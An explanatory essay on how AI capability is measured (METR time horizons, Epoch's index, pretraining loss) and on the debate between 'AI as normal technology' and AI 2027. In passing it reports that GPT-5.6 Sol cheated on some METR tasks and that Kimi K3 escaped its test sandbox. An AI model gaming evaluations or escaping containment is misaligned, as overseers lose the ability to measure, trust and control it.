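Unlike Epoch's scores, which have no natural unit, METR's are in hours. Its researchers, among them Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed human experts on tasks, then gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

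*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

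In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

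The speed of the trend is better established than any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

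Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends at different levels in other domains, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A field two orders of magnitude below a 12-hour horizon would be at about seven minutes. If its horizon doubled every four months, as some recent estimates suggest for software, it would reach 12 hours in a little over two years. Uneven abilities would then mostly reflect delay, but only if every field kept up that pace, including those where answers can't be checked automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons inferred from Epoch's index were 33 times those that OpenAI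 observed in its own internal work, at 80% reliability.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their conversion is

$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

The best models gained about 0.55 units of $C$ a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This growth is a straight line on Epoch's scale but a 7.6-fold increase every year when measured in hours. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the unit, and Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no unit is the right one. A rise from 130 to 140 on an index like Epoch's need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, for much the same reason that IQ points are not equal steps of intelligence.

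### When the summary numbers disagree

Another candidate for a single number does without benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually came next at each of $N$ points, its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and a lower loss means better prediction. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

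This striking break may reflect OpenAI's recent history more than AI in general. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep slope is catch-up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen code is small.

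Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage. This later training can have a very large effect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores appear to be on Epoch's public scale, where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

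The two measures show the acceleration at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time models trained to reason at length arrived. OpenAI's loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching change in pace. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning.

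Even a single index can combine companies that improved at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated Epoch's scores by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The line for the world's best model followed OpenAI first and Anthropic later, so extending it partly means forecasting which company will lead.

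### Abilities that no model has

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as jagged. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but could still miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a simple mistake during a long task.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to map this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten broad abilities, including maths, vision and memory, from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each up to 10 points, so that a well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

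Hendrycks also worked on *Safetywashing*, and the two results are compatible. A common factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model scores zero on a test, that test correlates with nothing and drops out of the analysis. One number could therefore explain nearly all the differences between models even if they all lack an ability that any office worker has. For the same reason, a high score on a common scale does not mean a model can do every part of a job or every step of an attack.

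### Systems outside the data

All these studies compare general-purpose models, mostly language models, with each other. Ho and colleagues sensibly dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which would exclude every system built for a single task. Courts' recidivism scoring tools, for example, can't be tested on coding, and neither can hospital software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The common factor is therefore not evidence that such tools are improving, and it doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many of them don't work.

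The correlation between benchmark scores is also weak evidence about how well a chatbot ranks job applicants. The model underneath may well be in Epoch's data, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning. Forecasting how a stranger will do at a job next year is a different kind of task, and a strong correlation among exam-like tests doesn't establish that models that do better on them also make better forecasts of this kind.

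Trends in benchmark scores also don't measure trends in harm. The formula for Epoch's index doesn't include how many people use a model or what safeguards surround it. A model can become much better at finding software flaws and do more good than damage if the people who maintain the software get to use it first. Fraud can grow for years without any improvement in the models, as more criminals learn to use existing ones.

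## The dispute with those who separate predictive from generative AI

If fraud can grow while the models stay the same, how people use AI may matter more than how capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a general version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform society over decades, as those did, with people and organisations in control throughout.

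### Why deployment might matter more than capability

The essay separates several stages between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models, and companies turn it into products. People then decide whether to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adjust. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference compare this last stage to the electrification of factories. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in capability need not have equally sudden effects.

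Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from predictive AI. In earlier work they had helped list about 50 applications, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that where errors can do serious harm, AI methods come into use decades after they are invented, and that safety is a major reason for the delay.

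One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software. It looked accurate in internal tests but did far worse in hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Scaled to 1,000 stays, their results were roughly these:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
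| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The tool missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. But the example also partly undercuts the essay, because although American hospitals may have been slow to take up modern methods, hundreds of them had already installed a tool that worked badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should worry less about how fast AI capability grows and more about how people deploy AI. Against phishing, for example, they would rely on email filters and browser protections, because restricting what a model can write would also stop it from writing legitimate emails.

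This works less well when a system causes trouble before release, as Kimi K3 did when it escaped from its test sandbox. Hospitals, regulators and customers have no chance to slow down a test, even if one calls it a kind of deployment.

### Doctors who don't wait for their hospitals

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known reply. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group considers sepsis tools and recidivism scores relics of the 2010s, when they were among the few applications where AI seemed useful. To install a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire IT experts and train its doctors. A doctor can consult a chatbot just by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether anything looks wrong.

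On this account the boldest users set the pace, and the caution of the average hospital hardly matters. The AI Futures Project supports the claim with several surveys:

| Group | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions |
| Legal professionals | Rose from 19% to 79% in a year |
| Programmers | 62% already used it to help write code |
| Government employees | 51% used it daily or several times a week |

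Only the last figure measures how often people use AI. In the others, a lawyer who tried a chatbot once may count the same as one who drafts everything with it. In reply, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but "use" included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is so large that the researchers probably asked different questions or reached very different doctors.

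Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. One study found that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

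The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, which has still transformed shopping. An official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one sitting, as some reporters suspected had happened in Washington in April 2025. (The government denied it.)

The group seems right that general-purpose models bypass the usual gatekeepers. A chatbot that comments on a treatment plan has a rather similar role to Epic's tool, which only alerted staff and left the decision to them, but often no hospital has tested the chatbot for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that second opinions are a sensible use, since even an unreliable system can help catch mistakes, and that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing over the decision. The surveys don't show many doctors letting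 a chatbot decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book warning readers not to judge one type of AI by another, yet their essay uses evidence about regression tools to forecast how slowly society will absorb much newer technology. They say the essay's thesis covers everything people call AI. The book and the essay don't quite contradict each other, because the book is about whether the technologies work and the essay is about the institutions that adopt them, which may be equally cautious about a regression and a chatbot. But then the 50 applications are good evidence only where an institution decides whether to adopt. For the same reason, doctors' enthusiasm for ChatGPT is weak evidence of how soon a court would let a language model set bail.

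### Where the two sides still differ

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they felt it mostly didn't address their argument. For the AI Futures Project, the central question is whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor gave that question little space because they think the main limits lie outside the AI system. Even with a better-designed model, people still have to wait for drug trials, new laws and experience on real roads. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

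Self-driving cars illustrate the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute their two decades of development to a slow loop in which developers could let cars drive in harder conditions only after the cars had proved safe in easier ones, and needed data from each stage to reach the next. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If future AI needs as little practice as a teenager, or less, the loop could run much faster. That is a reasonable objection to treating twenty years as a fixed requirement, although a car company would still need many miles of driving to show that fatal errors were rare.

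In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a more or less normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be normal at all. Their main disagreement is about how and when strong AGI could come about.

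Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in the lab by scaling up language models. They expect it to require long interaction with the world, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides expect models to match or beat expert scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagree about how well those scores measure the ability to do real work.

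### Checking the forecasts against 2026

The joint essay also contains a forecast that now looks wrong. Both sides thought that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had mostly worked from a single prompt. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew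 three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

For mathematics, then, the forecast failed more than two years early. One defence is that people chose the problems, but this is weak because many human researchers also work on problems someone else posed. A stronger defence is that mathematics is not a science because it needs no experiments. A proof can be checked without recruiting patients or building a factory, so Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits should matter least in mathematics. The results therefore don't show that AI could find a new drug equally fast. But the forecast has no exception for mathematics, and the *AI 2027* authors signed it too.

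*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree. A year earlier, they wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capability grows quickly. Their view is therefore hard to test with capability results alone. The better test is whether industries and laboratories change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

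Narayanan's position had changed little three days after the release, when the New York Times published his interview with Ezra Klein. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) describes him as arguing that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map. The title matches a distinction in the 2025 essay, where he and Kapoor argued for studying power, the ability to change one's environment, and said that intelligence matters less.

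They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that such events depend heavily on chance and that good human teams already come close to the best possible accuracy. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for accuracy to stop improving at the human level, since the best human forecasters had improved greatly since the 1980s.

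In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, their lead had been about 20 points.

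The prediction has survived, but only narrowly. The tie could mean that both teams have reached the limit of what anyone can know, or that the bots are overtaking the humans, in which case it would last only a few months. The next few rounds should help to show which explanation is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have complicated the test somewhat by counting AI among the tools that improve human ability, because a human team that may use the best bots should rarely lose to them by much.

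AI's tie with professional forecasters also doesn't show that predictive AI works. Someone forecasting an election can read polls and news reports and revise the estimate every day. A court's software may have three facts about a defendant, and the outcome can depend on an illness or a job offer that hasn't happened yet. Even far more data may not help much. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams thousands of facts about some 4,000 families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries did only slightly better than a regression with four variables. Language models might improve on that, but they can't use relevant facts that nobody recorded.

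Acting on a forecast about a person also hides some of the forecast's errors. If an employer rejects everyone whom a chatbot scores below six out of ten, the employer will learn which hires did badly, but never which rejected applicants would have done well. Metaculus, by contrast, can usually score an election forecast whatever the forecast was.

### Whether the law should target models or uses

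Wang, Selbst, Barocas and colleagues (2026) accept the split between predictive and generative AI but conclude that the law should target uses rather than models. That conclusion is easier to apply than the split. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for instance, requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists a hiring decision with a score or recommendation. The law can cover both a regression and a chatbot, so nobody has to decide whether the chatbot is predictive or generative.

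New York State has taken the other route for frontier AI. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The case for such rules depends on who can prevent the harm. A developer can test a model for hacking or weapons knowledge once, before release, while thousands of later users would each have to repeat the work. Criminals don't obey rules about use, and a developer can't recall weights it has published.

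The original "normal technology" essay, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, compares an AI model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison is a good argument against demanding perfect safeguards, but a much weaker one against requiring tests and reports. In his review for Jotwell, Paul Ohm reads Narayanan and Kapoor as calling new laws against catastrophic harm premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. This slightly overstates their present position, since in the joint essay they support required transparency from frontier developers, regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

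The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and uses, on separate timetables. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, but not those for general-purpose models:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
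| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can therefore already fine the developer of a chatbot model, while an employer who ranks applicants with that model has another year before the Act's high-risk duties apply. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime. The delay is weak evidence for the view that concern about powerful models pushes aside everyday harms, because it was due more to unfinished technical standards and complaints from business about the burden.

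### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks concerned them.

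The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which still concerned them much more. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are less informative about institutions than about individuals. A person can easily worry about two things after reading some headlines, but a parliamentary committee may have time for only one bill, and a newspaper has only one front page. Years of repeated warnings might also affect people differently from a few minutes of reading. The experiments can't rule out either kind of distraction.

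The AI Futures Project argues the opposite, that more effort goes into everyday problems than into catastrophic risk. By its estimate, papers on matters such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also estimates that Microsoft has more than 400 people working on responsible AI, while all companies combined have perhaps 125 researchers on extinction risk and alignment. The second number is rough, based on a 2022 projection of 500 such researchers worldwide and an assumption that a quarter of them work at companies. Even if the true number were twice as high, Microsoft alone would have had more people working on the everyday problems.
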